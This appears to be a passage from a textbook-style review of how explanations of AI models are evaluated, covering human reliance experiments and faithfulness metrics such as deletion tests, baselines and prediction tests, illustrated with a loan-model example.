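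The result also depends on how good the model is. If p is the model's accuracy, o is over-reliance and u is under-reliance, then

accuracy of the decisions = p(1 − u) + (1 − p)(1 − o).

Suppose o and u stay as they are in the example but the model's accuracy changes. With a model that is right 90% of the time, the explanations raise decision accuracy from about 83% to 86.5%. With a model that is right 60% of the time, they lower it from 68.5% to 61%. So an evaluator can make the same explanations look helpful or harmful by choosing a more or less accurate model for the test.

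People sometimes agree with a model's wrong answers by coincidence. A person who never saw the model's answers would still make some of the same mistakes, and a person who guessed at random on yes-or-no questions would match half of the model's errors on average. The evaluator therefore needs a third group that answers without seeing the model's output.

### When people and the model are equally good

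Bansal and colleagues noticed that the choice of model had affected much of the existing evidence. They listed eight earlier studies in which explanations had improved people's decisions. In all eight, the AI alone did better than people working with it. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with the AI 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%. In such a task, anything that makes people follow the AI more will raise their accuracy.

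They therefore ran experiments in which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks, and about 100 people remained in each condition after screening. In one task, participants judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive, and in another they did the same for 50 book reviews. The third task was 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Participants who judged reviews earned a bonus only if they scored above 90%, so they could not earn it by blindly following the AI.

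The important comparison was with a group that saw the AI's answer and its confidence, the estimated probability that the answer was right. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% with the answer and confidence, which was also better than the AI alone. When the AI also highlighted the words that supported its answer, people scored 88%, which was not significantly different from 89%. Explanations produced no significant gain on the other two tasks either.

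As in the example of the 100 decisions, the unchanged total hid two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations helped somewhat when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people found the AI's mistakes on those reviews obvious and learned from them to rely on it less. Participants found out after every question whether they were right. A loan officer may wait years to see whether a borrower repays, and she never learns whether the applicants she refused would have repaid, so she would have much less chance to learn from the AI's mistakes.

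The researchers also tried an adaptive version that highlighted evidence for the other answer as well when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less in those cases, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly, perhaps because doubting an answer is easier than finding the right one. Explanations written by an expert did no better, although more participants found them useful (53%, against 38% for the AI's, on the beer reviews).

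Participants' accounts suggest why they noticed so few errors. Only 17 said they had used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning, while 29 said they had used the highlights to read faster.

### Less trusting participants did better

In some experiments, trust and performance move in opposite directions. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, studied questions whose answers appear in a passage of text. They first had 40 people produce 156 explanations of answers, by highlighting the passage or in writing. Then 136 other participants worked with an AI that was right half the time. These participants saw the human explanations, highlights from two feature-attribution methods, text from ChatGPT, or no explanation.

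Participants found the human highlights more helpful than the machine ones, but participants who trusted the AI less and were less satisfied with the explanations generally performed better. The highlights from integrated gradients scored lowest for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust, yet the people who saw them performed best. The differences in performance between conditions were not significant, so they are no reason to prefer integrated gradients. The results do show that the helpfulness ratings would have been a poor guide for choosing explanations.

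As Pafla and colleagues acknowledge, the negative correlation between trust and score has a simpler cause than any fault in the explanations, which is that suspicious people have an advantage when half of the answers are wrong. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the same suspicion would probably lower the score. The correlation also doesn't show that distrust improved performance, because people who are good at spotting errors will both score well and trust the AI less.

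### Highlighted words about gender

People distrusted the bail classifier when they saw that it used race and gender. Schoeffer and colleagues tested whether this kind of suspicion helps people find errors. Their 600 participants read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. All of them saw the same AI recommendations, eight of which were correct. One group saw no explanation. A second group saw highlights from a classifier that used words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The third saw highlights from a classifier that used words associated with gender, such as "husband", pronouns and "engineering".

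People who saw the gendered words rated the AI less fair than those who saw the job-related words (2.54 against 3.53 out of 5). They also overrode it more. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a university summary by Gallaga, reports an increase of 4.5 percentage points. But they overrode right recommendations as well as wrong ones. Accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0% with gendered words. The differences were not significant.

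Participants who gave the AI the lowest fairness scores overrode 52% of its recommendations, and those who gave it the highest overrode 31%. The researchers looked more closely at the gendered group and found that the ratio of good to bad overrides was about the same at every level of perceived fairness. Disliking a model for using gender couldn't help anyone identify the errors here, because both classifiers gave the same recommendations on all 14 biographies.

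The explanations did change how the errors were distributed between women and men. Without explanations, participants wrongly classed 41.3% of the women professors as teachers, compared with 21.9% of the men. This gap of about 19 points fell to 9.7 when the highlights showed gendered words and grew when they showed job-related ones. Highlighting job-related words therefore led people to accept more errors that matched the stereotype. Someone could exploit this to keep a biased model from being challenged by leaving gendered words out of its explanations.

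It is harder to tell how much of that gap came from the participants' own stereotypes. All six of the AI's errors followed the stereotype, with three women professors classed as teachers and three male teachers classed as professors. A participant with no stereotypes who follows a random 60% of the recommendations will, on average, wrongly class 55% of the women professors and 40% of the male professors as teachers. At 70%, the figures are 60% and 30%, so the gap doubles from 15 points to 30 just because the participant follows the AI more. Schoeffer and colleagues left out errors against the stereotype because they are rarer in practice. An evaluator who wants to measure participants' prejudice should include them, since a participant who relies on stereotypes will catch those errors more often than errors that follow the stereotype.

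### When checking is cheap

The experiments so far suggest that explanations mostly change how much people follow a model. But Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that checking many earlier explanations took nearly as much work as doing the task. If reading an explanation takes as long as answering the question, people may reasonably skip it and accept the model's answer. On this view, explanations should reduce over-reliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

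In one experiment, participants had to choose which of a maze's four exits was the real one, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Four exits were better than a yes-or-no question because someone guessing would match the AI's wrong answer only a quarter of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the AI's chosen exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

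In the first experiment, 340 people solved mazes of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. In the largest mazes, the highlighted path reduced over-reliance, and people who had it chose the right exit more often. It did not reduce over-reliance in the small or medium mazes. The researchers had predicted a reduction in the medium mazes too, so their theory did not predict well how large a maze had to be for the path to help.

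Further experiments varied the effort of checking and the reward for it:

- A written version of the path ("left, up, right, up...") led to more over-reliance than the highlighted path in both the medium and the largest mazes. People did no better with it than with no explanation.
- When the path turned blue after passing through a wall, over-reliance fell to 0%. Only 15 people saw this version, and it practically announced the error.
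- When participants earned $0.50 for each correct maze instead of $0.01, they followed fewer wrong answers.

The last result means that a study that pays online workers the same whether or not they check may find more over-reliance than it would among people with something at stake. But many people in real jobs are also short of time and gain little from checking.

The maze experiments show that explanations can reduce over-reliance, but a maze is an unusually favourable case. The path is a complete proof, because anyone who traces it without meeting a wall knows that the exit is right, however the AI found it. The bank's letter offers no such proof, because an officer can check that the applicant's income is low without learning whether the applicant would repay or whether the model used income. The findings of Vasconcelos and colleagues provide better support for explanations that people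 can check directly against the answer, such as the passage that contains it or each step of a calculation.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can now turn technical explanations into ordinary prose that is easier to read. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts and heat maps from five explanation methods, with and without a written explanation by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. Both rose in all seven scenarios, and people with the least experience of such charts benefited most.

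A statistical analysis suggested that people trusted the AI more because they felt they understood it better. But Truss and colleagues did not test what people had understood, and they did not measure reliance. Trust rose in every scenario, which is good only if all seven models deserved more trust than people had given them. The language model was describing the chart, so its text also can't correct an unfaithful one. If the bank's chart wrongly showed income as the main factor, a clear description would make the error more convincing.

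Experiments that did measure decisions have given mixed results. In the 2026 experiment on persuasive and narrative explanations, people relied on the AI more without becoming more accurate, much like the officers in the example of the 100 decisions. When a language model argued for an answer, the accuracy of the high school graduates tested by Palod and colleagues rose from roughly 53% to 59%, but the study was so small that the gain could easily be due to chance. Truss and colleagues also cite a radiology study in which diagnoses were better with a language model's step-by-step explanations than with its ordinary answers. Radiologists may benefit more because they can compare each step with the scan in front of them.

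### What to measure with people

The bank has to observe loan officers making decisions to learn whether an officer who reads "postcode" will overturn the refusal. Her choice depends on her workload, her incentives and what she already suspects, which can't be calculated from the loan model. A language model may imitate her answers, but someone still has to compare them with what real officers do. Applicants also have to say for themselves whether they find a reason acceptable.

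An evaluation should at least report how many of the model's right answers and how many of its wrong answers people followed and overrode, broken down by the groups that the decisions affect. The evaluator should compare these counts with those for people who saw the model's answer and confidence but no explanation. Comparing the accuracy of people using the model with that of people alone and the model alone shows whether the combination is worthwhile.

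Studies should never report stated trust alone, or ratings of satisfaction, helpfulness or fairness alone. The law students' trust depended mostly on whether an explanation mentioned race and gender, even though the classifier stayed the same. Studies that report how often people agree with a model should also report the model's accuracy. If people agree with a model 94% of the time and it is right 80% of the time, they have followed wrong answers in at least 14 of every 100 cases. Over-reliance can also mislead when reported without under-reliance, because an officer who overrides every recommendation has 0% over-reliance and 100% under-reliance.

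## Scoring explanations by experiments on the model

An evaluator can learn whether the bank's letter helps loan officers by watching them, but has to change the loan model's inputs and record its outputs to learn whether the postcode drove the refusal. A faithfulness metric is a formula that turns the recorded outputs into a score for the explanation.

### The argument for leaving people out

Jacovi and Goldberg would keep people's opinions and evidence that people have marked as correct out of this score, since explanations must also account for a model's mistakes. They also exclude users' success at a task, because explanations could help users without showing how the model reached its answers. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when it is right and random punctuation when it is wrong, which could tell users when to trust it.

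A simple experiment on the model would reveal the fault in that system. If the evaluator deletes the highlighted content words and runs the model again, the output should change no more, on average, than when she deletes other content words at random. The argument holds up well here, because users' performance did not show this fault.

The case for leaving people out is weaker when it comes to designing the experiment. Someone has to decide what it means to delete a postcode and what the explanation claims. A heat map that highlights a dog's lead could mean that the classifier would fail without the lead, or that the lead alone is enough. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that every metric contains such decisions and that the general definition of faithfulness doesn't settle them. They note that Jacovi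 and Goldberg proposed testing an explanation against the causal story people read into it. An evaluator can't know that story without studying people. People's reading of the explanation should therefore influence which experiment the evaluator runs, even though their opinions should stay out of the scoring.

### Deleting and inserting

*RISE* (2018), which introduced an explanation method of that name for image classifiers, also defined the two tests that are now most popular. The deletion test has four steps:

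1. Rank the pixels by the importance that the explanation gives them.
2. Replace the most important ones with a neutral value, such as black. This value is the baseline.
3. Run the classifier on the altered image and record the probability of its original answer.
4. Repeat until no pixels are left, plot the probabilities, and compute the area under the curve.

A small area is good because it means the probability fell quickly. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the most important pixels first, so a large area is good.

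*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) describes an albatross photograph with a deletion area of 0.27, and takes this to mean that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the classifier no longer recognizes the albatross at all. That reading is exact only if the predicted probability of an albatross stays at 1 and then drops straight to 0. A steady decline from 1 to 0 as the first 54% of the pixels are removed gives the same area.

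Two related metrics suit explanations that cite a few parts of the input without ranking the rest. If f(x) is the probability that the model gives to its original answer, then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the cited parts)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(the cited parts alone).

A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the model needed the cited parts. Confusingly, a low sufficiency score is also good, because it means those parts were enough.

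Suppose the bank's model uses only the postcode and gives the applicant a 0.9 probability of refusal. With a neutral postcode, the probability is 0.1. One explanation ranks her postcode first, and another ranks income first, years in the job second and postcode last. The comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores use only the top reason from each explanation.

| Top reason | Deletion area | Insertion area | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
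|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Income | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.8 |

All four metrics identify the faithful explanation here. But an explanation citing all three inputs would get the same 0.8 and 0 as the one citing only the postcode, so the evaluator should compare explanations of equal length.

### Two causes that hide each other

Now suppose the model refuses anyone with a default on record at either of two credit agencies. Let x1 and x2 be 1 if the agency reports a default and 0 if it doesn't, so that f = max(x1, x2). Both agencies report a default for one applicant, and the model refuses him:

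- With both reports, f(1, 1) = 1.
- Without the first report, f(0, 1) = 1, so the change is 0.
- Without the second report, f(1, 0) = 1, so the change is again 0.
- Without either report, f(0, 0) = 0, so the change is 1.

A test that deletes one input at a time gives both reports a score of zero, although nothing else caused the refusal. An explanation that cites the first report has a comprehensiveness of 0, the worst possible score here, and a sufficiency of 0, the best possible score.

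Zero is correct in that the bank will still refuse the applicant if he gets only one agency to correct its report, but it wrongly suggests that neither report counted against him. One remedy is to average the effect of each report over both orders of deletion. The report deleted first has no effect and the one deleted second has an effect of 1, so each gets 0.5. This is the idea behind Shapley values, which SHAP estimates.

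Jacovi and Goldberg point out that heat maps, and tests that delete parts of the input, assume that each part contributes independently of the others. This assumption fails for the max function and often for real inputs, since a hostile film review may contain both "awful" and "terrible", and a photograph of a dog usually shows more than one part of the dog.

Deleting inputs cumulatively, as the deletion curve does, partly solves the problem. The probability falls once both reports are deleted, so an explanation that ranks them first and second scores better than one that puts an irrelevant input between them. But the whole drop comes at the second deletion, so someone reading the curve step by step could think that only the second report mattered.

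### Stability, retraining and random weights

Other checks don't depend on deleting parts of a single input. Stability tests follow from an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind much of the literature, which is that a model reasons similarly when it gives similar outputs for similar inputs. The evaluator changes the input slightly to x′, makes sure that the output has barely moved, and computes how much the explanation φ has changed:

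instability = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖.

An evaluator can report the average or the largest value over many small changes to the input. This is harder with text, because a word can't be changed by a small amount.

A stable explanation can still be wrong. If a bank sends every refused applicant the same "low income" letter, the letters have an instability of 0, whatever the real reasons for refusal. The test can also penalise a faithful explanation. The model max(x1, x2) outputs 1.00 whether the two agencies report severity scores of 1.00 and 0.99 or 0.99 and 1.00, but it depends on the first score in one case and the second in the other. An explanation that correctly moves all the credit from the first agency to the second, from (1, 0) to (0, 1), has an instability of 100.

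Retraining addresses a different worry, that a model's performance may drop after a deletion because it has never seen inputs with holes in them. ROAR, which Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) describe in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, retrains the model after each removal so that it learns to handle the altered inputs. However, the retrained model may rely on different inputs from the model being explained. In the earlier example of 100 applicants, the model used only postcode, and income predicted its decisions correctly 90 times. If the bank removed postcode and trained a new model to reproduce the old decisions, the new model could learn to use income and reach 90% accuracy. Removing the only input the old model used would then lower accuracy by just ten points. Retraining therefore measures how much information an input contains that the others don't, which may be very different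 from how much the original model relied on it.

The weight randomisation check is simpler. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers progressively replaced a model's learned weights with random numbers and compared the explanations before and after. In a related version, they trained the model on random labels, so it couldn't learn anything real about the classes. Some explanation methods depended only on the input image. An explanation that looks the same after the model has lost everything it learned can't describe what the model learned. But passing the check proves little, since a heat map of random noise would also change.

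### What replaces a deleted input

Every deletion test needs a baseline, the value that replaces the deleted feature, and a bad choice can reverse the result. If the evaluator "deletes" a refused applicant's low income by setting it to zero, the applicant looks even poorer and the model's probability of refusal may rise. The low income would then seem to have helped her. Replacing it with the income of a typical accepted applicant would probably lower the probability of refusal, so the low income would seem to have counted against her.

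Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 explanation methods on an image classifier and over 2,000 photographs. The ranking of the methods under the deletion test changed considerably depending on whether they replaced the deleted pixels with noise, a single value, a local average or another baseline.

They also proved that the problem occurs in linear models, the simplest kind. Take f = 3a + b, with a = 0.1 and b = 1. Setting a to zero changes the output by 0.3, and setting b to zero changes it by 1, so b matters more by this test. But adding the same amount of noise to each input changes the output three times as much for a as for b, so a matters more. In the proof, a zero baseline favours methods such as gradient × input, which multiplies each input's weight by its value. Noise favours saliency and SmoothGrad, which use only the weights. Both rankings are valid, because zeroing an input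 measures its contribution to the output and adding noise measures the model's sensitivity to it.

The insertion test gave more stable rankings, but for a bad reason. It starts from an image made entirely of baseline, which is unlike anything the classifier saw in training. Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the insertion score came from highly unnatural images like this, while 80% of the deletion score came from images still fairly close to natural ones. They suspect the insertion test mostly rewards methods that quickly turn the image back into something the classifier recognises.

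A good baseline should remove the information without making the image unnatural. Picard and colleagues found that none of the existing baselines they tested did both. With most of them, the classifier confidently named a class even when the baseline replaced the whole image. Picard and colleagues propose generating an image that brings the activity in the classifier's second-to-last layer to zero. By their measures, this improves the trade-off.

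A similar problem arises with language models. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that deletion-style metrics may remove more information under one attribution method than another, depending on how each method distributes its scores. This can make comparisons between methods unfair, so the paper proposes adjusting for the expected loss of information.

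An evaluator can also exploit these choices to favor one explanation method. PGI, a popular metric, measures how much the model's output moves when important inputs change. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) reports that an evaluator can choose the changes so that PGI matches SHAP or LIME exactly, which gives the matching method a perfect score.

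### When metrics disagree

Different metrics can rank the same methods differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises a study by Tomsett and colleagues in which popular faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly, and the method that came first on one metric often came last on another. A 2025 survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, found similar conflicts among deletion, insertion and two tests designed to reduce the problem of unnatural images.

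Some of this is measurement error, but metrics can also conflict when every measurement is exact. Shanklin and colleagues prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third metric, infidelity, can each rank two explanations in the opposite order from the others. A small addition to the credit model shows how. Let

f = 0.8 × max(x1, x2) + 0.2 × x3,

where x3 is 1 if the applicant has only just started his job, and all three inputs are 1. An explanation that cites the first credit report has a comprehensiveness of 0 and a sufficiency of 0.2. One that cites the new job has a comprehensiveness of 0.2 and a sufficiency of 0.8. Comprehensiveness is better for the new job and sufficiency is better for the credit report.

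Infidelity tests the actual numbers in a feature attribution. The evaluator subtracts an amount I from the inputs, uses the attribution φ to predict how much the output will fall, and averages the squared error over many choices of I:

infidelity = average of (φ · I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])².

The evaluator's choice of what to remove can decide which attribution scores better, even when the formula stays the same. For the original max model, the attribution (0.5, 0.5) gives the two reports equal credit, and (0, 0) gives them none. If the evaluator removes one report at a time, the output never changes, so (0, 0) gets a perfect score of 0 and (0.5, 0.5) gets 0.25. If she always removes both, (0.5, 0.5) gets a perfect 0 and (0, 0) gets 1.

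*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using several metrics and reporting where they disagree. That is sensible, but averaging them would be a mistake if they measure different things. Shanklin and colleagues prefer to choose a metric according to the explanation's purpose. Their main example is the notice that American lenders must send to refused applicants, stating the principal reasons for the refusal. They examined one bank's proposed procedure for selecting those reasons and found that the purpose of the notice justified some of the procedure's choices but did not settle others. For an applicant who wants to know what to fix, it would make sense to measure how the model's output changes when he fixes it. A regulator looking for forbidden reasons should also test each reason on its own, since a permitted reason can mask a forbidden one, just as the two credit reports masked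 each other.

### Whether the scores forecast benefit to people

These formulas don't measure whether anyone can understand the explanation. A complete list of a model's weights would be entirely faithful but useless to almost everyone. So it matters whether methods that score well also help people.

Colin and colleagues tested this with 1,150 people and six methods that produce heat maps. In each round, participants saw five images with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, heat maps. They then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images without heat maps. Each participant did three rounds. There were three tasks:

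- Participants had to notice that a classifier of huskies and wolves was really using the background.
- They had to learn how a classifier told two families of leaves apart, which non-experts can't do by themselves.
- They had to predict when a classifier would confuse kit foxes and red foxes.

A method's utility is the accuracy of participants who saw its heat maps divided by the accuracy of a group that saw none, averaged over the rounds. A control group saw maps of visually striking regions, computed without the classifier. About 30 people in each group passed the screening. Asterisks mark results significantly better than no explanation.

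| Heat map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Saliency was one of the worst methods for the huskies and one of the best for the leaves, so a score that ranks methods the same way on every task could not have predicted both results. Colin and colleagues compared utility with the deletion score for each method and task and found a weak, possibly negative relation. In the two tasks where heat maps helped, the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores.

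They conclude that faithfulness metrics predict usefulness poorly. This seems right for deletion, but the comparison has only six methods per task, so it is weak evidence that faithful methods are less useful. Deletion rankings also depend heavily on the baseline, so the result could mean either that faithfulness doesn't help people or that deletion doesn't measure faithfulness.

Colin and colleagues' more interesting explanation for the foxes is that a heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the classifier, but not which features of those parts mattered. If the map highlights the ears of both species, a participant still doesn't know whether their shape, size or colour matters. The researchers used an automatic measure of visual similarity to compare the highlighted regions of the two classes in each task. The more similar the regions were, the less the heat maps helped, and the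 foxes' regions were very similar for every method.

Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability is in the Eye of the Beholder*, had people and a classifier classify 60 photographs with all but the most important 5% of each hidden. They made four versions of each photograph, which differed in how that 5% was selected. Two explanation methods, Grad-CAM and XRAI, selected it for one version each. For the other two, an earlier group of people had selected it, either by looking at the important areas while a device tracked their eyes or by drawing around them.

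In the first experiment, 24 participants saw a word such as "desert" and decided whether the visible part of an image matched it. The second experiment used 24 new people and harder alternatives, such as "wheat field" for a desert. In the third, 32 of the same people rated from 1 to 10 how well each visible part depicted its category. The researchers then ran the classifier on the same images and counted how often the correct category was among its top five out of 365. This is close to a sufficiency test, since the classifier sees only the selected part.

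| Photographs | Method | People's errors (second experiment) | People's average rating | Recognised by the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.7 | 6 of 20 |
| Objects | XRAI | 7.5% | 8.6 | 10 of 20 |
| Indoor scenes | Grad-CAM | 6.0% | 7.2 | 0 of 20 |
| Indoor scenes | XRAI | 16.2% | 4.5 | 0 of 20 |
| Landscapes | Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 7.0 | 3 of 20 |
| Landscapes | XRAI | 19.4% | 5.7 | 0 of 20 |

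XRAI did better for objects and Grad-CAM for landscapes, in tests with both people and the classifier. Müller and colleagues describe this as broad agreement about the explanation methods. The agreement on objects is reasonably convincing, but the agreement on landscapes is based on three photographs, and people's error rates for landscapes didn't differ significantly between the two methods.

In indoor scenes, the classifier recognised nothing from 5% of the image. When the researchers revealed more, it did best with the regions XRAI selected, and recognition reached 90% once more than 30% of the image was visible. People did worst with XRAI's regions, but they saw only the 5% versions, so it is unknown whether seeing more would have changed that result. Anyone comparing human and automatic scores should show people and the classifier the same amount of the image, and preferably test several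 amounts.

Participants and the classifier differed most clearly on the parts that people had selected. Participants made errors about 4% of the time whether the parts came from eye tracking or from drawings. The classifier recognised 16 of 20 objects from the drawings but 7 of 20 from the eye tracking. The two sources showed similar content, but eye tracking left scattered blobs with sharp edges. Müller and colleagues suspect that people could ignore these edges but the classifier could not, which is again the problem of unnatural images.

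The experiments had no group without explanations, so they can't show that either method helps people. They suggest that an automatic test can sometimes predict which of two methods people will find easier to interpret, for one kind of image at a time. Müller and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment by Lu and colleagues in which people's results with four methods did not match the automatic metrics.

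### Agreement with evidence that people marked

Some automatic scores measure how well an explanation matches evidence that people marked in advance, such as Mohseni and colleagues' masks for photographs of animals. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, says that a match with the correct answer indicates faithfulness if that answer comes from the way someone constructed the data, and plausibility if it comes from human judgement.

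Automating the comparison doesn't change this. If the bank asks its staff to mark the evidence for refusal in 1,000 old applications, they will mostly mark income and debt. The "low income" letter will match their marks almost every time, and a letter that names the postcode will not. The metric then scores every future explanation against the staff's expectations about why banks refuse people, including any prejudices, with no further human input. Because the score comes from a formula, a reader of the report may easily mistake it for a fact about the model.

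A fixed set of marks also can't be right for every model. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* considers several models that give the same answer for different reasons. Scoring all their explanations against the same marks rewards a method that gives every model the same explanation.

People's marks sometimes agree with what a model uses. In Müller and colleagues' experiments, the drawings let the classifier recognise more objects than either explanation method did, although the methods were meant to explain that classifier. But an evaluator can't assume such agreement in advance. The husky classifier used the background, but people asked to mark the evidence in those photographs would have marked the animal. A heat map that highlighted the snow would have scored badly against those marks, although the snow was what Colin and colleagues' participants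 needed to see.

### Testing the metrics themselves

If metrics disagree, the obvious test is to try them on cases where the right answer is known. One early case was Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong heat map by Poppi and colleagues. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* reports that Fake-CAM beat leading methods on existing metrics. Maximum coherency, a new metric Poppi and colleagues proposed, correctly gave it a poor score.

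Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, built a much larger test for the written explanations of language models. They made two versions of the same model with different false beliefs, mostly by putting the false facts in its instructions. One version might believe that Rihanna is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but "she is a researcher" is a faithful reason only for the first. A good metric should score that reason higher for the first version. The researchers repeated this for fact-checking, analogies, counting objects and questions that need several steps of reasoning, with two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

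None of the seven metrics beat 50%, the score for guessing, on every task with both models. The most reliable was paraphrasing, which rewords the model's reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. It did significantly better than guessing in five of the eight combinations of task and model, but in those five it picked the faithful explanation only 56% to 61% of the time. The filler tokens metric, which replaces the reasoning with dots, picked correctly 82% of the time on fact-checking with Qwen but only 28% of the time with Gemma. No metric did significantly better than guessing on the questions with several steps.

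Some of the lowest scores are misleading because Zaman and Srivastava counted a tie as a failure. Two metrics scored between 0% and 8% everywhere, but they give yes-or-no verdicts, which can easily tie. Under this rule, a metric that tossed a coin for each explanation would score only 25%, and one that called every explanation faithful would score 0%. When the researchers used changes in probability instead of verdicts, the filler tokens metric rose from 1% to 82% on fact-checking with Qwen. An evaluator should therefore prefer graded scores, which Jacovi and Goldberg had recommended for a different reason. They argued that every explanation simplifies the model, so a strict test will eventually fail all of them.

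The known answers also have to be right. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether the supposedly faithful explanation was less surprising to each altered model than the other one. It nearly always was for fact-checking, but less than half the time for analogies, so the analogy results are weak evidence about the metrics. The models are also small and date from 2024. Tests of four of the metrics on versions of Qwen with up to 72 billion parameters showed no clear improvement with size.

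For feature attributions, *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) reports that PGI and its counterpart for unimportant inputs, PGU, had an overall error rate of 50%, while a new metric called AXE made no errors. But the same researchers designed both AXE and the test, so the result needs independent replication.

Most other recent benchmarks test explanation methods rather than metrics. *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs simple inputs with models whose correct attributions are known. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) does something similar for images, tables and time series, and uses the results to compare nine methods. An evaluator can also use such cases to test a metric, by giving it the correct attribution and a wrong one and checking which scores higher.

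The bank could do this with its own data before it relies on any metric. It would build one loan model that uses only the postcode and another that refuses applicants with a default at either credit agency. For each model, it would score a correct explanation and a plausible wrong one of the same length. A metric that scores "low income" higher than the postcode for the first model, or scores both credit reports zero for the second, is not safe to use on the bank's real model, for which nobody knows the correct explanation.

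## Having people and programs predict the model

A prediction test measures what a judge learns from an explanation about how the explained model behaves. An explanation can score well on every deletion test without teaching anyone this. The judge predicts the model's output first without the explanation and then with it, and the score is the gain in accuracy. The judge can be a person or a program, because the test checks each prediction against the model's real output.

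In the earlier example of 100 loan applicants, someone who has no letter and guesses that the model accepts everyone is right 60 times. The "low income" letter raises this to 90, a gain of 30 points. Once every applicant moves across the postcode boundary, the same letter lowers the number of correct predictions from 40 to 10, so the gain is −30 points.

### Forward prediction and altered inputs

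Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran two versions of the test with 32 trained undergraduates. The forward version had four steps:

1. Participants studied 16 inputs with the correct labels and the model's predictions.
2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back.
3. They returned to the 16 examples, which now came with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

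In the other version, participants saw an input, its correct label, the model's prediction and an altered copy of the input, then predicted the model's output for the altered copy. They did this twice, the second time with an explanation of the original prediction.

Someone who ignores the model and gives the correct answers will match a 90% accurate model 90% of the time. Hase and Bansal prevented this by including equal numbers of the model's right and wrong predictions, so knowing the correct answers didn't help. Similarly, half of the altered inputs changed the model's prediction.

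They attribute any improvement in the second round to the explanations. However, participants were also seeing the examples and answering the same questions for the second time, so some of the improvement could be due to practice. A group that did both rounds without explanations would have shown how much.

One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The table shows the gains in percentage points, with asterisks marking those that are statistically significant. The first two columns split the answers by subject, and the last two split the same answers by type of test.

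| Explanation | Film reviews | Income | Forward | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (weights for a few features) | 1.0 | 11.3* | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchors (a rule that usually gives the same prediction) | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototypes (a similar known case) | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | 9.5* |
| Decision boundary (edits that flip the prediction) | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| All four together | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

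Only two of the 20 gains were significant, and one in 20 would be expected by chance. The margins of error were around 8 to 13 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of five points. It suggests that most of these explanations did not help a lot, but it is weaker evidence that they did not help at all.

Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that the ratings predicted who would answer correctly. People rated the combination of all four explanations among the best, although it hardly improved their predictions about income.

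An explanation can fail when the input is altered. In one example, a model classed a film review containing "bittersweet" as positive, and the Anchors explanation consisted of that single word. When "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary", the model classed the review as negative. The explanation didn't help predict this because its rule covered only reviews containing "bittersweet".

### Recognising the model's choice

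*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) showed participants a photograph of a bird and four heat maps, each for a different species, and asked them to pick the species the classifier had chosen. The researchers hid the species' names so that participants could not rely on what they knew about birds. Without names or heat maps, participants could only have guessed, so the baseline was the 25% accuracy expected from guessing. Each study had 50 participants.

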